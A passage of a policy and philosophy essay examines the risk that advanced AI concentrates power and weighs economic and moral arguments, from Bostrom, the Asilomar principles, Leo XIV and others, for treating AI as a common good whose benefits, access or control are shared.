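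Anthropic's founders and trustees together number eleven people. Power is spread more widely than at a company with a single controlling founder, but the public elected none of the eleven, and other shareholders can do little to overrule them. Amazon and Google have no votes, but they have some influence because they rent Anthropic many of its chips.

Voting rights are also a slow way to stop someone from misusing AI. The trustees could replace directors, who could then dismiss an executive, but first they would have to find out what the executive was doing. That would require the audits, access controls and usage records that Forethought recommends. Share ownership doesn't guarantee any of these, so a company with a well-designed board could still leave a few insiders with dangerous access.

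### How worried experts are

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) includes the concentration of power among 24 risks from AI. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. It had 272 participants from around the world and ran for three rounds in late 2025.

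The experts rated the harm that each risk might cause by 2030 on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). "Power centralization" scored 3.47, and the highest score was 3.49. On average, the experts gave it an 18% chance of causing a catastrophe if governments and companies continued their existing practices (95% confidence interval: 12% to 25%). When all participants chose their three greatest concerns, 23.5% included it, and only weapons and cyberattacks were chosen more often.

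However, the 18% figure covers more than the chance of an AI-enabled coup. The survey's definition of power centralisation also includes the unfair distribution of AI's benefits. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths, the loss of democracy around the world or financial losses of more than $100 billion, which is less than a thousandth of the world's annual output. So one expert may have been imagining a dictatorship and another a few extremely rich companies.

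Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as summaries of belief, not as frequencies checked against real events. Experts have no past AI-enabled coups to learn from, and reading one another's arguments may bring their estimates closer together without making them more accurate. The confidence interval shows how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, but doesn't allow for errors they all share. Only those with relevant expertise estimated each risk's probability, so the 18% does not come from all 272 experts. People who study AI risks may also be more worried about them than other specialists are.

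The survey is more useful for comparing risks, since the experts judged them all on the same scale. They thought practical, affordable safeguards would cut the chance of a catastrophe from power centralisation by about two-fifths, from 18% to 11%, and the chance of one from competition between AI developers or states by more than half, from 17% to 7%. One participant thought concentrated power would be especially hard to reverse by technical means, because the organisations that build AI are often best placed to profit from it.

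## What kind of good advanced AI is

If control of advanced AI could let one state or a few people dominate everyone else, an obvious remedy is to treat it as a common good. People who propose this mean different things by it. Some think AI is like clean air, which everyone can breathe and nobody can keep from others. Others want to give it the legal status of the deep seabed, regulate it like the electricity supply, or simply make sure everyone benefits. AI also has many parts, and a label that fits a published algorithm may not fit a chip.

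### Rivalry and excludability

Economists classify goods into four types by whether they are rival and whether they are excludable. A good is rival if one person's use leaves less for others, as with a sandwich. It is excludable if someone can, at a reasonable cost, stop people from using it.

| | Excludable | Not excludable in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Rival | Private good: food, cars | Common-pool resource: ocean fish, groundwater |
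| Not rival | Club good: streaming services, uncrowded toll roads | Public good: national defence, street lighting |

According to Cole and McGinnis in *Elinor Ostrom and the Bloomington School of Political Economy*, Paul Samuelson distinguished private from public goods in 1954, James Buchanan added club goods in 1965, and Vincent and Elinor Ostrom added common-pool resources in 1977.

Each type of good has its own problem. There may be too little of a public good, because people who want it have reason to wait for others to pay for it, which economists call free-riding. People may overuse a common-pool resource, because a fisher has little reason to leave a fish in the sea if someone else may catch it. The owner of a club good can charge for it, but this excludes some people who could have used it without leaving less for anyone else.

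A good can also change type. *The Ostroms and the contestable nature of goods* (2022) explains that the Ostroms saw excludability and rivalry as matters of degree that depended on technology and institutions. Anyone with an aerial could watch any television channel until encryption let broadcasters restrict theirs to subscribers. A toll road becomes rival when rush-hour traffic fills it.

### Common heritage, utilities and the common good

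The common heritage of mankind is a legal status. The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea gave it to the seabed beyond national jurisdiction and to the minerals there. No state may claim them, and an international authority licenses mining and must share the proceeds fairly. The lumps of metal ore on the seabed are rival, since a company that takes one leaves one fewer for others, so a resource can be common heritage without being a public good. It was also easier for governments to agree on sharing minerals that nobody was yet mining commercially, whereas frontier models already have owners who have spent billions of dollars on them.

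A public utility is a service that people depend on so heavily that the law requires its provider to serve everyone on fair terms, usually at prices a regulator approves. The provider may be a private company. Water and electricity are typical examples. Both are excludable, because the provider can cut off a customer, and rival, because a litre of water or a unit of electricity that one household uses is not available to another.

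In political philosophy, the common good is what a community has reason to hold, govern or promote for all its members. Aristotle used the idea to judge governments, and thought those that served only their rulers had gone wrong. Calling AI a common good in this sense is a moral and political claim about whom it should serve, which no measurement of rivalry could prove or refute. But the terms are easy to confuse. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025) uses "common good" for ocean fish stocks, which the Ostroms would call a common-pool resource.

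### The parts of AI

*Beyond Private or Public*, a 2025 paper, calls large language models "quasi-public goods". A single label like this hides how much the parts differ.

| Part | Does one user leave less for others? | Can someone keep others out? | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published algorithms | No | No | Public good |
| Secret model weights | No | Yes, until a leak or theft | Club good |
| Published model weights | No | No | Public good |
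| Chips | Yes | Yes | Private good |
| Running a model | Yes, when the chips are busy | Yes | Private good |
| Training data | No | Sometimes | Public or club good |
| Published safety knowledge | No | No | Public good |
| Relative military advantage | Sharing it with a rival destroys it | Yes | Positional good |

Any number of developers can use a published algorithm at once. *Position* (2025), an argument for making AI companies release small versions of their models, cites the economist Kenneth Arrow's point that private investors spend less on inventions than would be best for society, because others can copy them. AI companies can partly avoid this problem by keeping discoveries secret, which turns a public good into a club good whose only member is the company that made the discovery.

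Model weights are easy to copy, but also easy to withhold while they remain on a well-guarded server. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes them as "excludable until leaked", and adds that almost all their value comes from combining them with compute, data and expertise. A leak is very hard to reverse. The owner can also give up control deliberately, and *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats the choice between a closed service, restricted access to weights and fully open weights as an act of governance. A leak or an open release can therefore turn the same weights from a club good into a public good.

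A chip can perform only so many operations a second, so one laboratory's training run takes computing time that another could have used. The same limit applies to running a finished model. When demand is low, one more user may not affect the others, as on an empty toll road, but when the chips are busy, somebody has to wait or accept a weaker model. An agent that works for hours uses far more chip time than a short answer.

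This computing time is scarce. Epoch AI's estimates imply that OpenAI had roughly one H100 for every 1,150 users at the end of 2025, not counting the half of its compute that went to research and training. If everyone in the world had an equal share of all the AI compute that existed then, about 400 to 500 people would share each H100. Giving everyone much time on a frontier model would mean taking chips away from other uses or building more.

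Training data is not rival, since two companies can train on the same web page. Whether its owner can stop others from using it depends on the data. A newspaper can put its archive behind a paywall but will struggle to recall articles that others have already copied. In New Zealand, the Māori media organisation Te Hiku Media collected 310 hours of recordings from 2,500 people in ten days and trained its own model of the Māori language. *AI as commons* (Kostakis and Tympas, 2025) reports that it also wrote a licence meant to prevent anyone from using the recordings against the community. Such restrictions can matter even though copying uses nothing up, because a model trained on people's work may compete with them or harm them.

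### Why sharing can destroy an advantage

A positional good is one whose value lies in having more of it than others. A spectator at a parade sees better by standing on tiptoe, but not if everyone else does the same. Military advantage works the same way. If AI makes one army four times as capable as its rival and the rival then gets equally good AI, the first army is no less capable than before but has lost its advantage.

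Many uses of AI also have value that doesn't depend on being ahead. A model that reads medical scans is just as accurate when a hospital in another country has it too. Businesses often care about both kinds of value. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), which models two AI companies mathematically, assumes that each company's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's.

How much a leader loses by sharing depends on the balance between the benefit of a capability to its owner and the harm to the other country. Suppose the leader has 4 units of capability and the follower has 1, and that sharing brings the follower up to 4. In medicine, each unit gives its owner 3 points and takes 1 point from the other country through lost exports. In weaponry, each unit gives its owner 1 point and takes 1 point from the other country.

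| Use | Leader before sharing | Leader after | Follower before | Follower after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 11 | 8 | −1 | 8 |
| Weaponry | 3 | 0 | −3 | 0 |

If the leader shares the medical AI, it loses 3 points and the follower gains 9, so both would be better off if the follower transferred 5 points to the leader in return. If the leader shares the weapons, the follower gains only what the leader loses, so no transfer can benefit both. Two evenly matched rivals might still gain from agreeing to have fewer weapons, because they would save money without becoming weaker relative to each other. For purely positional uses of AI, a deal on mutual limits is therefore more promising than a deal to share.

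A country can share a military advantage with its allies without losing its advantage over their common enemies. If the United States gave Britain its best military AI, both would be further ahead of Russia, although the United States would no longer be ahead of Britain. Resources' *Why we need to focus on global public goods* notes that defence is a standard example of a public good within a country, because it protects every citizen at once. The same weapons can therefore provide a public good to a country's citizens and a positional good in its relations with other countries.

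### Best efforts and weakest links

The amount of a public good can be the sum of what people contribute, but Hirshleifer (1983) showed in *From weakest-link to best-shot* that it can also equal the largest single contribution or the smallest. If three countries contribute 2, 5 and 9 units of effort, the world might get 16, 9 or 2 units of the good.

The economist Scott Barrett applied this distinction to international problems in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) and in his book *Why Cooperate?*. Deflecting an asteroid would take a single best effort, and one country might gain enough from it to pay for all of it. The polio vaccines were another best effort. An American charity paid for the research, mainly to protect Americans, and people around the world now use the vaccines.

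Eradicating a disease depends on the weakest contributor, because an outbreak in one country can spread to all the others. The last case of endemic smallpox was in Somalia in 1977. Eradication cost about $100 million in international aid and, by Barrett's figures, saved the world about $1.35 billion a year. The United States alone saved $150 million a year, more than the total aid, yet voluntary contributions were small and the programme nearly failed. Cutting greenhouse gases, by contrast, depends on the total reduction across all countries.

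AI capability is closest to a best-effort good, because one company's breakthrough can move the frontier whatever the others do. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two companies and defines the frontier as the higher of their capabilities. But unlike a deflected asteroid, which would benefit everyone automatically, a frontier model is available to most people only if its developer lets them use it. AI companies also have little reason to wait for someone else to build the technology, since they can sell access to it and want to be first, so the danger may be that they go too fast. In the paper's model, racing can remain an equilibrium, meaning that neither company would gain by changing course alone, even if safety improves almost as fast as AI can advance.

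AI safety depends on both kinds of contribution. Only one team has to discover a reliable way of detecting a model's hidden aims, but every developer that could build a dangerous model would then have to use it. Eradicating a disease is similar, since one team can invent a vaccine but every country has to control the disease. If each developer independently has a 99% chance of avoiding a catastrophe, the chance that all of them avoid one is about 95% with five developers and 60% with fifty.

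Only a few developers can build dangerous models as long as those models require enormous amounts of compute. That number will grow as better algorithms and open weights put the same capabilities within reach of more people. This is a reason to worry about the least careful developer even if the leading ones are careful.

Good defences make a careless developer less dangerous. A hospital that has repaired its software, for example, is safer when someone releases a model that is good at hacking. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that AI companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing failures and neglect how companies, governments and others would respond together if prevention failed. Preparing that response is also a public good, because many people benefit while a few pay for standby capacity or slow their work. Mengesha cites experiments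 modelled on climate change in which players stopped cooperating when they were unsure where the threshold for disaster lay, and AI developers face a similar uncertainty.

Mengesha proposes a public registry in which companies and authorities would record in advance what they would do in particular emergencies. A cloud provider might then discover before a crisis that its plan relied on a step a laboratory did not intend to take. The registry could give companies and authorities a better idea of each other's plans, though it would not remove the temptation to free-ride.

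### AI safety as a global public good

Blomquist and fifteen co-authors, from institutions including Oxford, the Carnegie Endowment and Tsinghua University, examine the case for calling AI safety a global public good. A company that makes its models safer bears the cost but protects people everywhere. Companies and countries may therefore spend too little on safety and hope to benefit from what others spend. Safety knowledge is also easy to share, and secrets in the field tend to spread eventually.

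The paper matches each kind of safety work to the kind of contribution it needs. Common standards need broad participation, because developers might otherwise move to the country with the weakest rules. Basic monitoring must cover everywhere people develop or use AI. For breakthroughs in verifying that a system is safe, it may be better to concentrate money on a few technical problems and then distribute the solutions.

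Blomquist and colleagues also see problems with the idea. If safety is everyone's responsibility, the leading developers may feel less responsible for it. Companies that have to share their safety research may do less of it. Poorer countries may suspect that safety rules are a way of holding back their development, as some did when richer countries asked them to limit emissions.

Some safety research also makes AI more capable. Learning how a model reaches its answers can help people supervise it, but it can also help them build a stronger one. A government that feared a rival might therefore keep such research secret. Testing protocols, incident procedures and shutdown mechanisms are easier to separate from capability. The paper argues for taking seriously the idea of treating advanced AI as a common good, but it recommends no particular policy and ends with a list of research questions.

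Even if the argument is right, it doesn't make AI itself a public good. Avoiding an AI catastrophe would benefit even people who had never used AI, whereas access to a closed model benefits only the people its developer allows to use it. Similarly, everyone near a nuclear power station benefits from its safety, but only paying customers get the electricity. Blomquist and colleagues point out that the chips, money and experts needed for safety research are rival and excludable, and that export restrictions can exclude whole countries from AI technology.

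Two statements from September 2024 make similar-sounding but different claims. Scientists from China and the West who met in Venice called for AI safety to be recognized as a global public good, while the Manhattan Declaration, signed by 21 researchers and policy specialists, promoted AI itself as a global public good.

In a review of Barrett's book, the philosopher Jonathan Anomaly (2009) warned against stretching the term "public good". Barrett had argued that protecting human rights is a global public good because violations distress people everywhere. Anomaly replied that, if the distress were the problem, covering up massacres might be a cheaper way to provide the good. There may be strong moral reasons to give everyone access to AI, but they don't follow from calling it a public good.

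### Economic type and ownership

Governments run many roads and water systems even though neither is a pure public good. They could exclude people from both, and one person's use of a crowded road or a litre of water leaves less for others. Public ownership has other justifications. For instance, everyone needs water, and laying competing sets of pipes would be wasteful. Conversely, private donors can pay for public goods, as the charity behind the polio vaccines did.

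According to Cole and McGinnis, Elinor Ostrom constantly reminded readers to distinguish a resource from the institution that manages it. The ecologist Garrett Hardin had argued in 1968 that herders would ruin a pasture open to all unless it became private property or the government controlled access. Ostrom studied many cases in which local people had managed a shared resource themselves, often for a very long time. Kostakis and Tympas also have institutions in mind when they call for AI as a commons. They want the people who use and contribute to AI to maintain and govern it together. Te Hiku Media is one of their examples, although its chips are private goods and it restricts the use of its recordings.

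It is especially hard to infer who should own AI from what type of good it is, because the owner's decisions partly determine the type. Model weights are a club good only if their owner keeps them secret, so calling them a club good can't justify the secrecy. The classification is more useful for predicting a policy's effects. Publishing a frontier model's weights would let everyone have a copy, but most people would still have to rent chips to run it. A public data centre could give some of them computing time, but its managers would have to decide whose requests to run first.

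## The arguments for treating advanced AI as a common good

The economics of AI can't settle whom it should serve, so the case for treating it as a common good has to be moral or political. The best-known version is the common good principle in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which holds that anyone who develops superintelligence should do so only to benefit humanity as a whole and to serve ethical ideals that most people share. *Superintelligence 28*, a guide for an online reading group on the book, says that a joint project was hard to start while few people thought the technology important, but that people could already agree on a principle. It adds that they had a good reason to agree early, because they didn't yet know who would gain most from ignoring the principle.

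Researchers took up the idea at a 2017 conference in Asilomar, California. The last of the 23 principles in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) repeats Bostrom's principle almost exactly and adds that superintelligence should not be for the benefit of "one state or organization". Under two other principles, AI of any kind should "benefit and empower as many people as possible", and all of humanity should share the prosperity it creates. More than a thousand AI researchers signed the principles.

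In *AI Should Provide a Shared Benefit for as Many People as Possible*, Conn (2018) asked several academics what they thought of the shared benefit principle. Joshua Greene, a Harvard psychologist, took it as a message to whoever builds the most powerful AI, sent before anyone knows who that will be: "It's not yours." The philosopher Patrick Lin worried that benefiting as many people as possible could justify seriously harming a few. His objection is weaker against Bostrom's principle, which includes everyone.

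Pope Leo XIV gave the idea a religious basis in his May 2026 encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, a letter that sets out Catholic teaching. The encyclical describes the common good as more than the sum of individual benefits, so Leo XIV would not accept Lin's trade either. He relies on the universal destination of goods, an old doctrine that God gave the earth to everyone and that private property is legitimate but always subordinate to that purpose. He now includes patents, algorithms, digital platforms, technological infrastructure and data among the goods meant for everyone.

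Leo XIV pairs the doctrine with subsidiarity, the principle that higher authorities should support families, communities and local organisations without taking over what they can do themselves. He does not want a central authority to run all of this. Subsidiarity usually limits governments, but he argues that it should also limit the large technology companies, because they are the highest level in the digital world.

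These statements do not specify what people should share. It could be the benefits of AI (such as money or new medicines), access to it, or control over how companies and governments develop and use it. People can have one of these without the others. For example, a villager could receive a yearly payment from AI profits without being able to use AI, and a paying subscriber could use it without having any control over its development.

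### Humanity's contribution

The most familiar argument starts from where AI came from.

1. Frontier models depend on knowledge and writing that people produced over many generations.
2. AI companies used most of it without asking or paying.
3. Anyone who profits from other people's work owes them a fair return.
4. Therefore, AI companies owe humanity a share of what their models produce.

Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, estimated what it would have cost to pay people to write the training data for 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. Even at low wages, the estimates were 10 to 1,000 times the cost of training the models. Williams (2026), in *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons*, contrasts the trillions of dollars that AI companies hope to earn with the low billions that contributors can expect, most of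 which is Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books.

The estimate measures how much work went into the data, which is different from how much the companies owe. Rebuilding every road a delivery firm uses would cost far more than the firm's vans, yet nobody thinks the firm owes the difference. Many of the writers had also already been paid for their work, or wrote for pleasure.

Williams compares AI companies to the landowners who enclosed England's common land between about 1600 and 1800. Many villagers lost their rights to graze animals and gather firewood there when the land became private property. The comparison has a weakness, because villagers lost the use of a fenced field, but a web page is still there after a company has trained a model on it. Williams replies that enclosure also destroyed the way of life that had sustained the commons. Wikipedia, open-source software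 and science all depend on people who check contributions, and too many poor machine-written ones could overwhelm them. *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* (2025) criticises AI developers for treating these resources as though they could draw on them forever at no cost.

Even so, contributing to something does not make a person its owner, just as a teacher doesn't own a former pupil's novel. *The algorithmic muse and the public domain* (2025) uses John Locke's theory that people acquire property by mixing their labour with what was common, and argues that labour can justify a right only to what a person made. The paper applies this argument against people who claim copyright in a picture generated from their short description. By the same reasoning, someone who posted a recipe online may own the recipe but not part of Claude.

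Paying people for their contributions would also be an odd way to benefit humanity. Suppose a model trained on 10 trillion words earned $1 trillion, all of which was divided among the writers by word count. Someone who had published 100,000 words would receive $10,000, and someone who had never learned to write would receive nothing.

One reply is that the contribution was collective from the start. The philosopher Mathias Risse (2021), in *Data as Collectively Generated Patterns*, argues that data has no close equivalent among the things whose ownership we already understand. He says its value comes from patterns across many people, which no individual produced. Salomé Viljoen, a legal scholar, argues in the Yale Law Journal that individual rights can't represent the interests that data creates across a whole population, and that people need to govern data production democratically. Most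 of the people who built up human knowledge are dead, and it is hard to see why their work should belong to AI companies more than to anyone else.

Locke's limit also applies to the companies. If people gain a right only to the value their labour adds, a company's work on a model can't entitle it to all the value that came from other people. The argument therefore supports giving the public a share of that value more strongly than it supports public ownership of the models.

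*Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (2025) suggests that the public should get access in return. Patents and copyrights expire because knowledge ultimately belongs to the public, and libraries let people read whether or not they can pay. On this view, models that learned from public knowledge shouldn't be available only to those who can afford them. The comparison with patents is of limited help because a patent typically lasts 20 years and a frontier model may be out of date in one, so a public that had to wait for a company's rights to expire would get only obsolete models.

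### The low cost of copying

A second argument would apply even if a company had written all its training data itself.

1. Once a model exists, giving another person the use of it costs only chip time and electricity.
2. It is wasteful to deny people something that is worth more to them than it costs to provide.
3. Companies do this whenever they charge much more than the running cost or refuse harmless users.
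4. Therefore, everyone should be able to use AI at about the cost of running it.

Suppose a medical model costs $100 million to train and 10 cents to run for each consultation. If the company charges $2, a patient who would pay only $1 goes without. The consultation was worth 90 cents more to that patient than it would have cost to provide, and nobody gains from withholding it.

But if the price were 10 cents, the company would never recover its $100 million, and investors who expected this would not have paid for the model. Frontier developers also have to pay for failed experiments and for the next model, which may cost several times as much. This is a strong objection to forcing companies to sell at cost.

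This argument is weaker as a defence of whatever price a company chooses. If patients wanted a billion consultations, adding 10 cents to each would cover the training. A company could charge more in rich countries than in poor ones, or a government could pay for the training and let everyone use the result at cost. People who think AI companies are moving dangerously fast might welcome lower profits because they would reduce investment, although that would also delay useful medicines.

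Volunteers probably couldn't replace the investors. Linux, an operating system that volunteers wrote, competes successfully with Microsoft's Windows. The legal scholar Yochai Benkler has explained why such projects can outperform companies. As *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* summarises his theory, they do well when people can divide the work into small, separate pieces and easily combine the results. Collecting data and testing models may fit that description, but a frontier training run needs thousands of expensive chips working together for months, and somebody has to pay for them.

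The argument also says nothing in favour of sharing AI whose value depends on others not having it, as with many weapons.

### Risk to people who never agreed to it

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) imagine a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. If superintelligence could destroy humanity, building it puts her in danger too. They therefore think fairness requires that she also benefit if it goes well.

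1. Developing superintelligence exposes everyone alive to some risk of catastrophe.
2. Most of those people have not agreed to this.
3. Anyone who exposes others to a serious risk without their agreement owes them compensation.
4. Nobody could compensate them after a catastrophe, because they might all be dead.
5. Therefore, everyone should receive a share of the benefits if there is no catastrophe.

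Suppose the risk of death is one in a thousand and each person would want $5,000 to accept it. Compensating eight billion people would cost $40 trillion, roughly a third of the world's annual output. No AI company could pay that now, though the owner of a superintelligence might be able to.

One objection is that people routinely impose risks on one another without paying compensation. Most societies don't require drivers to pay every pedestrian they pass. Bostrom and colleagues partly accept this objection. They warn that making innovators pay for the risks they impose, without crediting them for the benefits they bring to others, could discourage useful experiments. The girl in Azerbaijan might gain a great deal from AI-designed medicines even if nobody set out to compensate her. But unlike drivers and pedestrians, who can help change traffic laws and mostly impose similar risks on one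 another, she has no influence over AI companies and poses no comparable risk to them.

Compensating people for the risks of advanced AI may not be enough. If a stranger played Russian roulette with your head and left you a large sum of money, you would still have a complaint. People put at risk have a claim to help decide how much risk is acceptable, as well as to be paid for bearing it. Giving each of them a veto would stop almost every new technology, so they would need to decide through governments or some other shared institution.

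Another worry is that sharing AI would increase the danger. If a model could help design a pandemic virus, publishing its weights would give that ability to terrorists as well as doctors. Bostrom and colleagues consider the possibility of a "doomsday device" that is cheap and easy to build once someone has invented it. In that case, they think, the world might need intensive global surveillance, strict suppression of dangerous knowledge or even a singleton. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom concludes that greater openness looks mostly beneficial in the short term, but that its later strategic effects are complex.

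This is a decisive objection to giving everyone unrestricted access to dangerous models. It doesn't refute the argument from risk, which calls for compensation and a say in the decision rather than unrestricted access. The benefits of a dangerous model can be shared without releasing it, just as a laboratory can supply the whole world with a vaccine while keeping the virus locked up. But restricting the model to a few people gives them more power over everyone else.

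### Freedom from domination

1. People are unfree if someone else can interfere in their lives at will, even if that person never does.
2. Whoever alone controls sufficiently advanced AI could gain this kind of power over everyone else.
3. Once that happened, nobody else might be strong enough to limit the power or take it away.
4. Therefore, the people it would affect need a share of control, or checks that they can enforce, before anyone gains the power.

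This argument applies even to a generous holder, because it concerns whether other people could stop the holder if it became less generous. Leo XIV makes a related point when he calls for "disarming" AI, which for him includes rejecting the assumption that technical power gives its owner a right to govern. He also thinks making AI behave more ethically is not enough if a small group decides what counts as ethical.

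Advanced AI might also make domination last longer. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist whom Conn quotes, points out that death regularly forces power to change hands. If AI led to treatments that greatly extended life, a dictator could use them to stay in office.

The obvious danger in sharing control through a common authority is that the authority could come to dominate everyone else. To stop anyone from secretly building superintelligence, it might have to inspect data centres around the world and punish governments that refused. Unlike a company, which a hostile government can oppose, a world authority might have no rival to check it. Mind Matters' *Asilomar AI Principles* (2021) already describes the principles as a few vague aspirations behind a "top-down control regime". The principles give no one power over AI, though they don't explain who would decide which ideals are widely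 shared.

Subsidiarity is a partial answer. An international body could set limits on the most dangerous models while countries, towns, hospitals and unions decided how to use the rest. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* describes a related alternative to private owners and a central regulator, in which the people who depend on a resource make decisions about it together. But some decisions can't be local, because if one country permits a model that could cause a pandemic, people everywhere are in danger. The international body would still need some power over its members, and they would need ways to limit that power, such as courts and control over the body's budget.

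Leo XIV says little about what such institutions would look like. In a commentary for the Harvard Kennedy School, Risse welcomes the pope's call to manage data as a common good but finds the encyclical much stronger on principles than on institutions. Leo XIII, whose 1891 encyclical on industrial labour was the model for this one, had endorsed a specific kind of institution, the trade union.

Risse also criticises Leo XIV for never mentioning China, which uses AI to watch its own people and sells the technology to dozens of other governments. This raises perhaps the most difficult objection, that if a trustworthy democracy is ahead, it may be safer for it to keep its lead than to share AI with autocracies. Courts, elections and newspapers can restrain the democracy, but an autocracy could use the same models to make its own citizens less free, even if they were shared to promote freedom.

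The objection is convincing when the only alternatives are a democratic lead and unrestricted sharing, but it doesn't show that a democratic lead would be harmless. Foreigners can't vote in American elections, so the girl in Azerbaijan would depend on the goodwill of American voters and the officials they choose. Those officials might also use AI to weaken the courts and elections that made their country trustworthy. A democracy could reduce the danger by sharing control with other democracies and agreeing with its rivals on limits that bind both sides. It could also give its rivals' citizens medicines and other benefits without giving their governments better tools for surveillance.

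### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

The last argument appeals to self-interest. Two countries that dislike each other might still agree to share AI to protect themselves against a large loss, just as people insure their houses.

1. Nobody knows for certain who will build superintelligence first.
2. For most people, each additional amount of wealth or power is worth less than the one before.
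3. They are therefore better off with a guaranteed share than with a small chance of getting everything.
4. Therefore, they should agree now to share superintelligence, whoever builds it.

Bostrom and colleagues apply this to power as well as money. They think most people would prefer certain control over their own life to a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90% chance of controlling nobody's, not even their own. The reasoning draws on the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what principles people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their place in society. Unlike in Rawls's thought experiment, some of the uncertainty about who will win the AI race is real.

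It is only partly real because everyone can see that the United States is ahead. A country that expects to win has less reason to insure itself against losing, but it could still accept an unequal deal. Suppose one country has an 80% chance of winning a race in which the winner gets 100 units of wealth and the loser gets none. Suppose also that satisfaction grows with the square root of wealth, so four times as much wealth brings twice as much satisfaction. The table gives the average satisfaction each country can expect.

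| Arrangement | Favourite | Underdog |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| Each gets 50 units | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| Favourite gets 70, underdog gets 30 | 8.4 | 5.5 |

Both countries gain from any deal that gives the favourite between 64 and 96 units, so the favourite would reject an equal split but should accept 70. If the favourite moves further ahead, the underdog will probably get worse terms the longer it waits.

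The calculation assumes that both countries dislike gambling. A ruler who wants to dominate the world may care little about a comfortable share of it. *Superintelligence 28* adds that extra resources might remain valuable for longer in the future, for example if people could use them to buy more years of life.

A more serious problem is that the winner may break the agreement. One participant in the reading group expected everyone to support the common good principle until somebody got ahead, after which the leader would not share. An example in James O'Sullivan's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025) supports this worry. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit with a mission to benefit humanity. When its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, employees threatened to leave and Microsoft, its largest investor, offered to hire them. Altman returned within days,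 and board members who had opposed him resigned. The dispute was about Altman's honesty rather than sharing AI, but it showed how little a board with a formal duty to humanity could do when investors and staff opposed it.

Keeping the promise might at least be cheap. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that 5% of the world's output could give everyone $40,000 a year if the economy were 50 to 75 times as large as in 2017. The economy would have to double about six times, which they consider possible after superintelligence. A government that rich would need only a little generosity to end poverty, so they think making sure future leaders are not completely selfish matters more than making them very altruistic. They call this minimum "epsilon-magnanimity", after the Greek letter mathematicians use for a very small quantity.

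A leader gives up much more by sharing power than by sharing money. It can give away 5% of an enormous fortune and still be enormously rich, but if it gives others a veto, it may no longer get its way. The parties would therefore need to carry out the power-sharing part of the agreement before the race was over, while each could still make the other keep its word.

### Objections to starting from superintelligence

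Both Bostrom's principle and the last Asilomar principle concern a technology that doesn't exist yet. O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, thinks talking about AI this way helps the companies that build it. Their executives warn that superintelligence could destroy humanity and then present themselves as the only people responsible enough to build it. They can treat concentrated power as a regrettable necessity and public debate as a luxury. Meanwhile, software already tracks warehouse workers' movements, and governments use AI for surveillance.

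He would rather start with decisions people can make now. Workers could bargain over the software used to manage them, citizens' assemblies could decide whether their town uses facial recognition, and the public or cooperatives could own important computing resources. He says none of this depends on whether superintelligence ever arrives.

O'Sullivan may be right about the companies' motives but wrong about the technology. He wrote in December 2025 that, since the mid-twentieth century, researchers had been promising human-level AI within a couple of decades. Within a year, AI had helped prove the Riemann hypothesis and was writing most of the code at leading AI companies. It has become much harder to dismiss superintelligence as a story told to investors.

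But his criticism reveals a weakness in the common good principle. The principle applies only to superintelligence, and nobody has agreed on how to tell when a model qualifies. A company can therefore endorse it without giving anything up, because the duty to share might never begin. Leo XIV's version avoids this problem because it covers the algorithms, infrastructure and data that companies own today.

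Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, argues in the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years, because companies, democracies and religions can do things that no individual can. He sees AI as another way to extend relationships between people, and thinks it becomes dangerous and less useful when engineers separate it from those relationships. His example is Kaizen, a Japanese approach to manufacturing after the Second World War, in which factory workers received carefully chosen information about the whole production process and could then improve their own part of it.

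Bostrom's definition of superintelligence excludes companies, so the disagreement is partly about words. But if intelligence belongs to a network of people and machines, as Weyl believes, sharing it would depend less on who owns the best model than on who takes part in the network and can correct its mistakes. Weyl also has little interest in whether the East or the West will win, and compares their contest to a race towards a wall, in which the winner is the person who swerves.

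Weyl's comparison leaves out an important restraint on companies, which depend on employees who can refuse to cooperate. The owner of a superintelligence might not need such employees. That possibility is a good reason to keep superintelligence in the debate, even if O'Sullivan is right that people should also govern the AI they already have.

### Benefits, access or control

Someone who accepts all five arguments is committed to sharing more than money, but no single argument supports sharing everything.

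| Argument | Benefits | Access | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's contribution | Yes, as a fair return | Yes, if access is the form the return takes | More over data than over models |
| Low cost of copying | Only those that come from using AI | Yes, where wider use is safe | No |
| Risk without agreement | Yes, as compensation | No, and it may require restrictions | Yes, over how much risk to accept |
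| Freedom from domination | No | Only if nobody can withdraw it at will | Yes |
| Ignorance of who will win | Yes | Yes, for those who would otherwise go without | Enough for people to run their own lives |

Benefits are the easiest to share, because a company can pay them out without giving up its models or its authority. *The Windfall Clause* (2020) proposes that AI companies promise in advance to donate part of any extraordinary profits. But payments alone could still leave the world very unequal. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard warns that a company could claim to share prosperity by paying for subsistence welfare while its owners became immensely rich.

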